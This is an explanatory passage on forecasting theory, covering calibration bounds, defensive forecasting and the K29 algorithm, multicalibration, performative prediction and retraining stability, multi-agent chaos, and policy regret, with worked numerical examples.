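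Lower bounds have risen too. Fair coin tosses alone force an error of order √T, an exponent of 0.5. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the exponent to 0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389 with an adversary that ignores the forecasts. The last column below omits constant factors.

| Bound | Year | Order | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1998 | T^0.667 | 10,000 |
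| Upper | 2026 | T^0.663 | 9,500 |
| Lower | 2024 | T^0.544 | 1,830 |
| Lower | 2021 | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, from coin tosses | earlier | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. The method behind the better upper bounds has the forecaster announce 0.3 on days when he would put the chance of rain at 0.6, so calibrated forecasts can be far from honest ones.

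### Defensive forecasting

Hiding the random draw does not help when people read the forecast before they act. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) drops the requirement to hide it. The forecaster announces a definite number, and nature sees that number before choosing the outcome.

A gambler called Skeptic tests the forecasts by betting against them, and the forecasts are bad if Skeptic grows rich. In each round, Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. The forecaster then picks p, nature picks the outcome y, and Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). A positive stake is a bet that the event will happen more often than forecast.

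Vovk and colleagues proved that Skeptic never gains if S is continuous. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p and no money changes hands. If S is positive everywhere, he announces 1, and since y − 1 is never positive, Skeptic can't win. If S is negative everywhere, he announces 0. A continuous function that takes both signs must pass through zero, so these are the only three cases.

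The K29 algorithm applies this idea to a Skeptic who bases bets on the forecaster's past errors. It uses a kernel K(p, q), which measures how similar the forecasts p and q are. Each round has four steps.

1. Read any information x about the case, such as a student's grades. The example below has none.
2. Compute S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), summing over all past rounds i. A positive S(p) means that events happened more often than forecast when the forecasts were near p.
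3. Announce a p with S(p) = 0. If there is none, announce 1 if S is positive and 0 if it is negative.
4. Observe the outcome y and add the error y − p to the record.

The contrary environment produces a 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. One possible kernel is K(p, q) = exp(−4(p − q)²), which equals 1 for identical forecasts and about 0.37 for forecasts 0.5 apart.

In round 1 there are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and any forecast is allowed. The forecaster chooses 0.5, the outcome is 0, and the error is −0.5.

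In round 2, S(p) = −0.5 K(p, 0.5), which is negative for every p, so the forecast is 0. The outcome is 1, and the error is +1.

**Round 3.** The two errors give S(p) = K(p, 0) − 0.5 K(p, 0.5). This is 0.82 at p = 0 and −0.17 at p = 1, so it crosses zero in between. Setting it to zero and taking logarithms gives the forecast p = 0.25 + 0.25 ln 2, or about 0.42. The outcome is 1, so the error is +0.58.

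The fourth forecast is 0.93, and the outcome is 0. Every forecast still misses by at least 0.5, but the errors no longer build up in one direction. To see why, let A be the total error so far and e the next error, so that (A + e)² = A² + 2Ae + e². If the forecaster chooses its forecast p so that 2Ae is not positive for either outcome, A² grows by at most 1 per round. After T rounds, the total error is at most √T and the average error at most 1/√T. K29 limits many such totals at once, each weighting the errors by a different continuous function of the forecast.

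The kernel determines which errors count. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers the case where the forecaster tracks only the overall total, as if all forecasts were equally similar. The method then repeats the previous outcome as its next forecast. Against the contrary environment, it would forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 while the outcomes were 1, 0, 1, 0. Every forecast would be completely wrong, even though the average forecast would match the average outcome.

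### How the two methods escape the contrary environment

With a suitable kernel, K29's forecasts settle near 0.5 in the contrary environment. If each error is weighted by ½ − p, the weight and the error have the same sign whenever p differs from one half, so the products never cancel. Each product is at least half the distance from p to 0.5. For one such kernel, Perdomo and Recht's general bound keeps the total of these products below √(4T/3), so the average distance from 0.5 is at most 2.3/√T, or 0.023 after 10,000 rounds.

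The forecasts then cluster just above and below 0.5. Comparing each forecast exactly with 0.5 would separate the rounds with the event from those without it, and the counterexamples of Oakes and Dawid rely on this separation. But a continuous test gives 0.4999 and 0.5001 almost the same weight, so it mixes the two groups, and the measured frequency is close to one half. Vovk and colleagues conclude that no observer who reads forecasts with finite precision can detect the failure.

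The two methods therefore relax different requirements. Foster and Vohra keep the exact test but hide the random draw from nature, while Vovk and colleagues let nature see everything but exclude tests whose results change abruptly at a particular forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, study another option, in which the forecaster announces an interval instead of a single probability.

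*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised guarantee from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's bets. Perdomo and Recht instead round K29's forecast at random to one of the two nearest grid values. If K29 gives 0.89 and the grid has steps of 0.05, the forecaster announces 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which average 0.89. The probability of announcing a given grid value then changes continuously with K29's forecast, so the continuous guarantee also applies to the randomised forecasts. With about T^(1/3) grid values, the total error is again of order T^(2/3).

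Calibration under continuous tests is also easier to achieve. The usual measure, smooth calibration error, weights each error by a function of the forecast and takes the largest total over all functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. Several algorithms keep it to order √T. In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, that no forecaster can improve on this order. Coin tosses don't suffice for the proof, since a forecaster can offset past errors with forecasts slightly off one half. Ji and Gu's adversary makes such corrections harder. If it has rained more often than forecast, the adversary raises the chance of rain above one half, so the forecaster has to forecast an even higher chance to catch up. If the total error still reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until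 the end so that the error can no longer shrink.

### Multicalibration

Forecasts can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for a particular group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may depend on the information x, the forecast p, or both.

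Multicalibration also requires forecasts to be calibrated within groups of rounds, which can remove the benefit of misreporting. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) constructs a case in which the context x tells the forecaster the true probability of the event. It sorts rounds into three groups by whether the forecast is well above that probability, well below it, or close to it. A forecaster who announces 0.3 when the probability is 0.6 can no longer offset an earlier overestimate, because the two errors belong to different groups. The forecaster therefore has to be nearly honest, and honest forecasts accumulate random errors of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Since ordinary calibration allows a smaller error, multicalibration is strictly harder in general.

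When the tests are continuous in the forecast, the bound is also of order √T. For a finite collection 𝒞 of tests c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, K29 keeps every total Σ c(x, p)(y − p) below √(T|𝒞|), where |𝒞| is the number of tests.

### Calibration on outcomes that the forecast influences

Perdomo used such algorithms to answer the question that Morgenstern and Simon had argued over. In his model, each person has features x that the forecast p cannot change. The forecaster announces p, and the probability of the outcome can depend on x and p in any way. This probability may jump as p changes, so it need not have a fixed point.

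The forecaster runs an online multicalibration algorithm on n people in turn. Before each person, the algorithm settles on a rule fᵢ that turns features into a forecast, and the forecaster keeps all n rules. For each later person he picks one of them at random and announces the forecast it gives. Perdomo proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this randomised predictor satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log|𝒞| + log(1/δ))/n)

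for every test c in the collection, where E stands for the expected value and R(n) is the algorithm's bound on the total error in n rounds. With K29, 100 tests and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.21 after 10,000 people and 0.021 after a million. A hundred times more data makes the error ten times smaller, which is the best possible rate even for forecasts without influence.

First, the online algorithm's guarantee holds for any outcomes, including those that react to the forecast, so the n weighted errors observed in training total at most R(n). Second, each observed error equals the expected error of that round's rule plus a chance deviation. Given everything that happened before, the deviation averages zero, so the running sum of deviations is a martingale. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits this sum to order √n with high probability. Third, the predictor picks each rule with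 probability 1/n, so its expected error is the average of the rules' expected errors. Combining the first two bounds and dividing by n shows that, with high probability, this average is at most R(n)/n plus a term of order 1/√n.

The third step assumes that a forecast has the same effect whichever rule produced it, and that people respond to forecasts the same way after training as they did during it. If people grow used to the forecasts or remember earlier ones, the guarantee no longer holds. When the assumptions hold, the theorem improves on the fixed-point results of 1954 because it doesn't require the public's response to be continuous and it gives a method for producing the forecasts.

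In the school with a cut-off at 0.5, students forecast to have a higher dropout risk than that get help. Students drop out with probability 0.9 without help and 0.1 with it. A multicalibrated predictor randomly announces numbers just below and just above 0.5, about equally often. About half the students then get help and about half drop out, so the forecasts match the average. But whether a student gets help depends on a tiny random difference in the forecast. Rounded to whole percentages, the forecasts look like a well-calibrated 50 percent, but a counsellor who knows the cut-off could tell from the exact forecast whether a student's risk is 0.9 or 0.1.

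### Calibrated forecasts with a high loss

Perdomo's counterexample shows that calibration can have drawbacks. In it, g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to ½ and p − 0.01 for forecasts above ½. Suppose the predictor announces ½ or ½ + α with equal probability. The event then occurs with probability 0.51 after a forecast of ½ and 0.49 + α after a forecast of ½ + α, so the average outcome and the average forecast are both ½ + α/2. Under a continuous test c, the remaining error is 0.005 × (c(½) − c(½ + α)), which approaches zero as α shrinks.

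Here, a calibrated forecaster must stay close to one half on average. Weighting each error by ½ − p again gives a product whose average is 0.01 times the distance from p to one half. This average is never negative, so the products do not cancel out. If the expected error under this test is at most ε, the forecasts are therefore within 100ε of one half on average. The expected squared loss for each definite forecast shows how much accuracy this loses.

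| Forecast p | Probability g(p) | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The calibrated predictor has a loss of about 0.25, essentially the highest that any forecast can produce, and explains none of the variation in the outcomes. A forecaster who always announces 0 is wrong by one percentage point but has a loss 25 times smaller. Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated predictors are performatively stable, so no other forecast would do noticeably better on the data that the calibrated predictor generates.

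However, a low loss isn't always a better guide. At the school, forecasts near 0.5 have the lowest available squared loss, also 0.25, but half the students then go without effective help. Announcing 1 for everyone would give a loss of 0.9 but cut the dropout rate to 10 percent.

### What calibration certifies

Calibrated forecasts match the observed frequencies, including any effect the forecasts themselves have on the outcomes. This is useful to a reader who has only the forecast to go on, but calibration reveals little about the forecaster's skill. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 1 on every rainy day and 0 on every dry day. In the same review, Foster and Vohra note that forecasts of 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days are miscalibrated, although they are more informative than the constant 0.5.

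Checking calibration on more groups of days catches some uninformative forecasts. If the weather follows the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on even days and on odd days, but not on days that follow two dry ones. However, no finite test can reliably distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing about the process. Alvaro Sandroni proved that if the informed forecaster almost always passes a test, the ignorant one can also pass it almost always, on every sequence, by randomising. The proof again uses the minimax idea. If he knew nature's randomised strategy, he could almost always pass by announcing its probabilities. The minimax theorem then gives him one randomised strategy that works on every sequence without that knowledge.

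Calibrated forecasts also don't necessarily narrow down what will happen. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) makes this point about prediction sets, which list plausible outcomes and should contain the true one with a stated probability. In Perdomo's counterexample, a set with one outcome is right only about half the time when the forecasts are near one half. To contain the true outcome in 90 percent of cases, the forecaster would have to list both outcomes at least four times out of five. If he announced 0 instead, a set containing only "no" would be right 99 percent of the time. He can't learn this from his calibrated record, because he almost never announced anything far from one half.

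## Retraining on data the model has influenced

An organisation whose model has lost accuracy usually retrains it on recent data and deploys the new version. If the model influences its data, the new version changes them again. Perdomo and colleagues call this loop repeated risk minimization. In each round, the learner deploys a model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and retrains:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the least expected loss on data from D(θₜ).

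A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Under squared loss, retraining replaces the theatre's forecast p with the frequency of sell-outs that followed it, 0.3 + 0.5p. A theatre that starts with a forecast of 0 therefore repeats the sequence of Morgenstern's regress, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on. Each round halves the distance to the stable forecast of 0.6, so after ten rounds the distance is below 0.001.

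### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way whenever ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, where the constants ε, β and γ describe the environment and the loss.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by some amount, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most ε times that amount. Earth mover's distance measures the difference between two distributions as the least total work (probability times distance moved) needed to turn one into the other. Raising the theatre's forecast by 0.1 raises the chance of a sell-out by 0.05, so ε is 0.5.

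The other two constants concern the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the model. The smoothness β limits how much this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ is the least the slope rises when the model moves by one unit. Squared loss, (y − θ)², has slope 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and ρ is 0.5.

The proof for a one-parameter model compares what retraining does to two starting models, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the retrained models, and suppose neither lies at the edge of the allowed range.

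1. On the data from D(θ′), the expected loss is lowest at G(θ′), so its slope there is zero.
2. Replacing those data with data from D(θ) moves them by at most ε|θ − θ′|, which changes the slope at G(θ′) by at most βε|θ − θ′|.
3. On the data from D(θ), the slope is zero at G(θ) and rises by at least γ per unit. At G(θ′) its size is therefore at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ εβ|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ gives |G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ρ|θ − θ′|.

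Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, which is below 1. The distance between successive models shrinks geometrically, so the sequence converges. There can be only one stable model, because retraining leaves stable models unchanged but brings any two different models closer together.

The stable model is also near the performatively optimal one if the influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. For the weaker theatre response, 0.54 + 0.1p, the bound is 0.2 and the true distance is 0.0125. For the original response the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two forecasts between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart.

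### How retraining fails

The theorem can fail if any one of its assumptions is dropped. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is yθ, which has no curvature. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best model on those data is θ = −1. That model makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens however small ε is, even though a stable model exists at θ = 0.

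A jump in the response has a similar effect. In the contrary environment, where the event happens only after forecasts below one half, retraining from a forecast of 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No finite ε bounds the response across the jump, and no forecast is stable.

When the influence is smooth but strong, retraining may still settle, but the result depends on where it started. The bank example has ρ = 1.2 because its response curve has a slope of 1.2 in the middle. An analyst who begins with a forecast of 0.4 ends near 0.15, and one who begins with 0.6 ends near 0.85, so the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

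### Strong influence with a straight-line response

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when predictions strongly influence outcomes. In its example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The actual watch time is a + bp, where p is the prediction, a depends only on the video's quality, and b is the strength of the platform's influence. Without a penalty, retraining converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. If b is 1.5, for example, the predictions grow without limit.

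Adding δp² to the squared loss changes the retrained prediction to (a + bp)/(1 + δ). With δ = 1 and b = 1.5, the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a quarter per round, and the predictions approach 2a. Two videos with a equal to 10 and 20 minutes end up with predictions of 20 and 40 minutes, while people watch them for 40 and 80. These predictions are half the true values but rank the videos correctly. Without the penalty, the only stable predictions would be −20 and −40 minutes, which are impossible watch times.

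Even the ranking can be wrong if the platform's influence differs between videos. Suppose the 10-minute video has b = 1.5 and a 15-minute video has b = 0.5. With the same penalty, their predictions settle at 20 and 10 minutes, which ranks them in the wrong order.

A forecaster can also skip most of the retraining if the response is a straight line, a + b × forecast. The theatre's first three forecasts are 0, 0.3 and 0.45. The second step is half as long as the first, so b is 0.5. The forecast of 0 led to 0.3, so a is 0.3, and the stable forecast is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This shortcut fails if the response is curved or changes over time.

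Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by their predecessors. If a fixed share of each round's training text is machine-generated and the rest is fresh, high-quality text, each round multiplies the model's remaining error by the machine-generated share. With 90 percent generated text, 35 percent of the initial error remains after 10 rounds and 1 percent after 44.

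The error falls far more slowly, roughly as t^(−0.1), if the developer keeps all earlier text and adds new text in the same proportions. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Both results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the sampling errors that can accumulate when models learn from each other's output.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

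If the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists even when ρ is above 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ slightly exceeds 1. If the learner accepts a stability error of τ, there are hard cases at ρ = 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for an error of 0.001.

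PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. Such a problem is like looking for a dead end in a building whose rooms are connected by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor in and one out, and a short program lists the corridors of any room. A visitor starts in a room that has a way out but no way in. She can never return to a room, because that would require an extra way in, so she must eventually reach a dead end. But the number of rooms can grow exponentially with the length of the program, and nobody knows a method that always finds a dead end much faster than walking.

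A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for one would give efficient algorithms for all of them. Another such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues consider efficient algorithms for these problems unlikely.

Their construction turns a search for fixed points into a search for stable models. Under squared loss, retraining on the data produced under model x returns the average outcome g(x), and g can be almost any function, depending on the environment. Given a continuous function T whose fixed points are hard to find, the construction sets g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), so retraining moves the model a fraction λ of the way from x to T(x). The stable models are exactly the fixed points of T, and choosing a small λ brings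 ρ close to 1 without changing them.

The problem stays hard even if g is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. If the parameters were unbounded, the learner could find the stable model by solving linear equations. Restricting each parameter to a range, such as 0 to 1, makes the problem hard because the learner doesn't know in advance which parameters will end up at an end of their range.

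Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a learner can study the environment only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of retrainings it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, regardless of what it computes in between.

The problem is easy with a single parameter. The bank's analyst can publish a forecast of 0.3 and check whether failures are more frequent than that. If they are, some correct forecast lies above 0.3, and otherwise one lies at or below it. The analyst can locate a correct forecast to within 0.001 in about ten rounds by halving the remaining interval each time.

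A learner could also add a penalty that raises γ until ρ falls below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may remove the stable models worth finding. In Hardt's video example, the penalised predictions are stable, but only for the penalised loss, and they are wrong by half.

### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both the hardness and the missing fixed points by having the learner draw a model at random from a list for each person, who then responds to that model. This random mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss than the mixture on the data that the drawn models produce.

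The theorem applies to no-regret algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If a learner runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds, the uniform mixture of the T models it deployed is stable to within the learner's regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map, provided the loss is bounded.

The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. The mixture's expected disadvantage against θ* is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected difference in loss between θₜ and θ* on D(θₜ). In each round, the learner observes this difference on only one draw from D(θₜ). As in Perdomo's proof for calibrated forecasts, the observed differences deviate from their expected values by zero on average, so the deviations contribute nothing to the sum in expectation.

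The observed differences add up to at most the algorithm's regret. The regret bound holds even when the environment chooses each loss after seeing the model, so it also holds for data that react to the model. Dividing the sum by T gives the result. Compared with Perdomo's theorem, this one covers many more losses and lets the model change people's features as well as their outcomes.

One suitable algorithm, follow the leader, retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. The older data damp the oscillations. For example, if the response is g(p) = 1 − p and the first prediction is 0.2, retraining on only the latest batch alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Follow the leader also moves to 0.8, but then averages the two resulting frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, and stays at 0.5.

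In the contrary environment, follow the leader forecasts the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, it proceeds as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From round 3 on, the forecast is exactly 0.5 in odd rounds and approaches 0.5 from below in even ones. After 1,000 rounds, the regret against a constant forecast of 0.5 is about 3.1, so the mixture of the 1,000 forecasts is stable to within 0.0031. The mixture is stable even though no individual forecast in it is, because the event happens about half the time overall and no constant forecast would do much better than 0.5 on those data.

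### Why mixtures are easier to find

The hardness result applies to a single model that must be the best reply to its own data, whereas a mixture only has to do well on average over data from many models, some of which may be poor replies to their own data. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, but players who use no-regret algorithms reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which their strategies may be correlated.

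Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, use the minimax theorem to explain why stable mixtures exist. In their argument, a challenger names a rival model and tries to beat the learner on the learner's own data. If the learner knew the rival in advance, it could deploy the same model and tie. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the minimax theorem then implies that, for any margin, however small, there is a single mixture that no rival beats by more than that margin.

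Convexity is essential here, and the usual losses of neural networks are not convex. For example, the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, falls as θ moves away from the outcome z. If z always equals the deployed θ, the learner's loss is always 1. For any mixture the learner uses, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have an expected loss of at most 0.75 on the same data, so every mixture is unstable by at least 0.25.

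There may also be a limit on how often a learner can deploy a new model. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For general convex losses, the no-regret method needs on the order of 1/τ² deployments to reach a stability error of τ, or a million for an error of 0.001. Farina and Perdomo's later algorithm needs about d log(1/τ) for a model with d parameters, ignoring constants and smaller factors, or around 70 for ten parameters and the same error. Each deployment reveals the average slope of the loss, which lets the learner discard a large part of the remaining parameter range. The learner then computes the mixture weights without further deployments.

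If the loss and the response satisfy the assumptions of the contraction theorem and ρ is at most 1, the learner can replace this algorithm's mixture with a single, equally stable model with the average parameters. The result covers ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. It doesn't extend to the contrary environment, where the average forecast is close to 0.5 but no single forecast is stable.

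### Stable but bad

A stable model or mixture gives its owner no reason to retrain, but it may have a high loss or harm the people it predicts. Perdomo's calibrated forecaster is stable, but its forecasts stay near one half and have nearly the highest possible loss, when a forecast of 0 would be almost perfect. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions *maximize* performative risk in some cases, and leave open which natural conditions would make stable models optimal.

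The mixture happens to do well in the contrary environment, where its loss approaches 0.25. This is the lowest possible loss there, and a forecast of 0.5 achieves it. At the school with the cut-off, a stable mixture leaves about half the students without effective help, as calibrated forecasts near 0.5 do. Retraining can't correct this, because it never compares the students' results with those under a different policy.

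### Learning from a sample that has reacted

These theorems assume that each round's data come from the people the model will serve, but organisations often test a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model retrained on such a group will perform on the whole population. In one example, a company tests a navigation service on drivers in San Francisco and then releases it across the Bay Area.

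The bounds limit how much worse the model can do on the population than on the sample, and how much worse it can do than the best available model. They grow with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the predictions. Each further round of retraining on the same people adds to the possible distortion. The distortion can grow exponentially if k, the sensitivity of the data multiplied by 1 + Lₐ, is above 1. Here Lₐ limits how much retraining changes the model when the data change. For k = 1.5, the relevant factor in the bounds is 1 after the sample has reacted once and about 13 after five reactions.

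In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. The drivers in San Francisco might trust the app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere avoid whatever it recommends. The company would then see excellent test results, but the model would fail on release.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes those predictions less accurate. The sample was 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3 percent) had changed in at least one recorded feature.

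With 95 percent confidence, the expected population loss of a model refitted to the changed data is at most 0.30 higher than its loss on the sample. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this margin, and the possible reaction to predictions accounts for the other 0.29. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 on the same logarithmic scale, so 0.30 is a wide margin even though the response is only 3 percent.

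Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that helps more of its clients can guarantee less about how its model will perform on new ones. Strictly, the trade-off applies to this guarantee, because the bounds are worst-case limits and actual errors may stay small even when many people respond. The bounds also assume that similar models produce similar data, and a fixed cut-off can violate this assumption.

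The original model, fitted before anyone in the sample had reacted, has the tightest guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend releasing that model and using the later rounds only to estimate how many people will respond to it.

### Several predictors of the same outcome

Retraining becomes less stable when several organisations predict and influence the same outcome. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that forecast prices and move them by trading. In its model, each fund's prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, with a strength that could represent the fund's capital. The sum of these strengths is the collective influence, L.

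Each fund predicts with a weighted average of d features. After every round it lowers the weights that increased its loss and raises the others, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. If the learning rates are small enough for the given influence, the funds converge under mild conditions to a combination of models that is stable and optimal. But for any fixed common learning rate, the dynamics can become chaotic once L is large enough, even with two features.

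Suppose all the funds start with the same weights, and let p be the weight on the first of two features. In the simulated example, the stable weight is 0.7, and each round changes log(p/(1 − p)) by −20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7). A fund whose weight is too low raises it as if no other fund were correcting. Because all the funds do this at once, their combined effect on the outcome is large, and they overshoot the stable weight.

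With η = 0.05, small deviations from 0.7 die out only if L is below about 8.5. At L = 14, a weight that starts at 0.20 moves to about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, with no settled pattern. Lowering η to 0.01 raises the limit on L to about 47, so a lower η only delays the instability if new funds keep entering the market.

Piliouras and Yu prove Li-Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two come arbitrarily close together again and again, but also keep moving apart. Piliouras and Yu show that the weights can follow a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous process on a single number with such a cycle must be chaotic.

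Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to many predictors. If each one runs a no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture over the rounds is stable for all of them, however many there are and however strongly they influence the data. By contrast, an earlier convergence theorem required the squared ρ values to sum to less than 1, a condition that fails for four predictors with ρ = 0.5 each.

A mixture of models can be stable even if the individual models never settle down. In the chaotic example, the weights still average 0.7 in the long run, because p keeps returning to the same range and so the changes in log(p/(1 − p)) must nearly cancel. But a fund has to trade on this round's weight, not the long-run average. With a fixed learning rate, it also has no guarantee that its average regret will vanish. Even with that guarantee, the stable mixture is over *combinations* of models, so competing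 funds could use it only if they all drew their models from the same past round.

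## Environments with memory and irreversible mistakes

Most results on retraining assume that a model has the same effect every time someone deploys it. But people also respond to what a forecaster did in the past. Suppose that each week a flood-warning office either reports the risk honestly or exaggerates it. The public trusts the office in the first week, and in each later week only if the previous week's report was honest. The office's weekly loss is as follows.

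| | Public trusts the office | Public distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Exaggerated report | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Exaggerating always reduces the current week's loss by 0.2, but an office that always exaggerates loses the public's trust after the first week. Its total loss over 100 weeks is 79.2, compared with 20 for an office that is always honest.

The exaggerating office nevertheless has lower ordinary regret, because the alternatives are evaluated on the same weeks of trust and distrust. Honest reports in the exaggerating office's weeks would have led to a loss of 99.2, so that office has no regret. The honest office has a regret of 20, because exaggerating in its weeks of trust would have led to no loss.

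### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts. It compares the learner with someone who secretly plays other actions while the environment responds to the learner's real ones. A learner can even keep its regret low by bringing about conditions in which every alternative does badly too. They proposed policy regret instead:

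policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − the least value of Σ fₜ(y, …, y) over all actions y.

Here fₜ is the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far, and the sums run over all T rounds. If the learner randomises, the first sum is an expected value. The exaggerating office has a policy regret of 59.2 and the honest office has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. In this example it does not, since the honest office has an ordinary regret of 20.

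No learner can keep its policy regret low in every environment with unlimited memory. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The learner has no data before round 1, so its program alone determines the probability that it starts with each action. One of them, say A, has a probability of at least ½. Suppose the loss is 0 in round 1, and in every later round it is 1 if the learner started with A and 0 if it started with B, regardless of its later actions. The learner's expected loss is then at least (T − 1)/2, while always playing B gives zero loss. Policy regret therefore grows linearly with T. Ordinary regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss within each round.

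An environment that can run the learner's program can cause similar harm without making everything depend on round 1. EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among several actions, lowers the probability of actions that have led to losses. Arora and colleagues consider an environment that runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that the copy gives it. EXP3 ends up choosing uniformly at random, and its loss grows linearly with the number of rounds. A player who always chose the same action would lose far less, because the copy would soon give that action a very low probability.

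### When the memory is short

Learners can do better if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues divide time into blocks of τ rounds. The learner repeats one action throughout a block, then gives the average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm, which treats the block as a single round. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a block can depend on actions from earlier blocks. With ten-week blocks, the flood-warning office would have an average loss of at least 0.72 when it exaggerates and at most 0.28 when it is honest, so it would learn to be honest.

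If the algorithm's ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret with blocks is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks give the algorithm fewer observations, which usually raises the first term, but they reduce the effect of earlier actions, which lowers the second. When R(J) is of order √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3) and the bound is of order T^(2/3). For EXP3 with k actions, the leading term is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, with two actions and a memory of one round, the blocks last 47 rounds and this term is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round.

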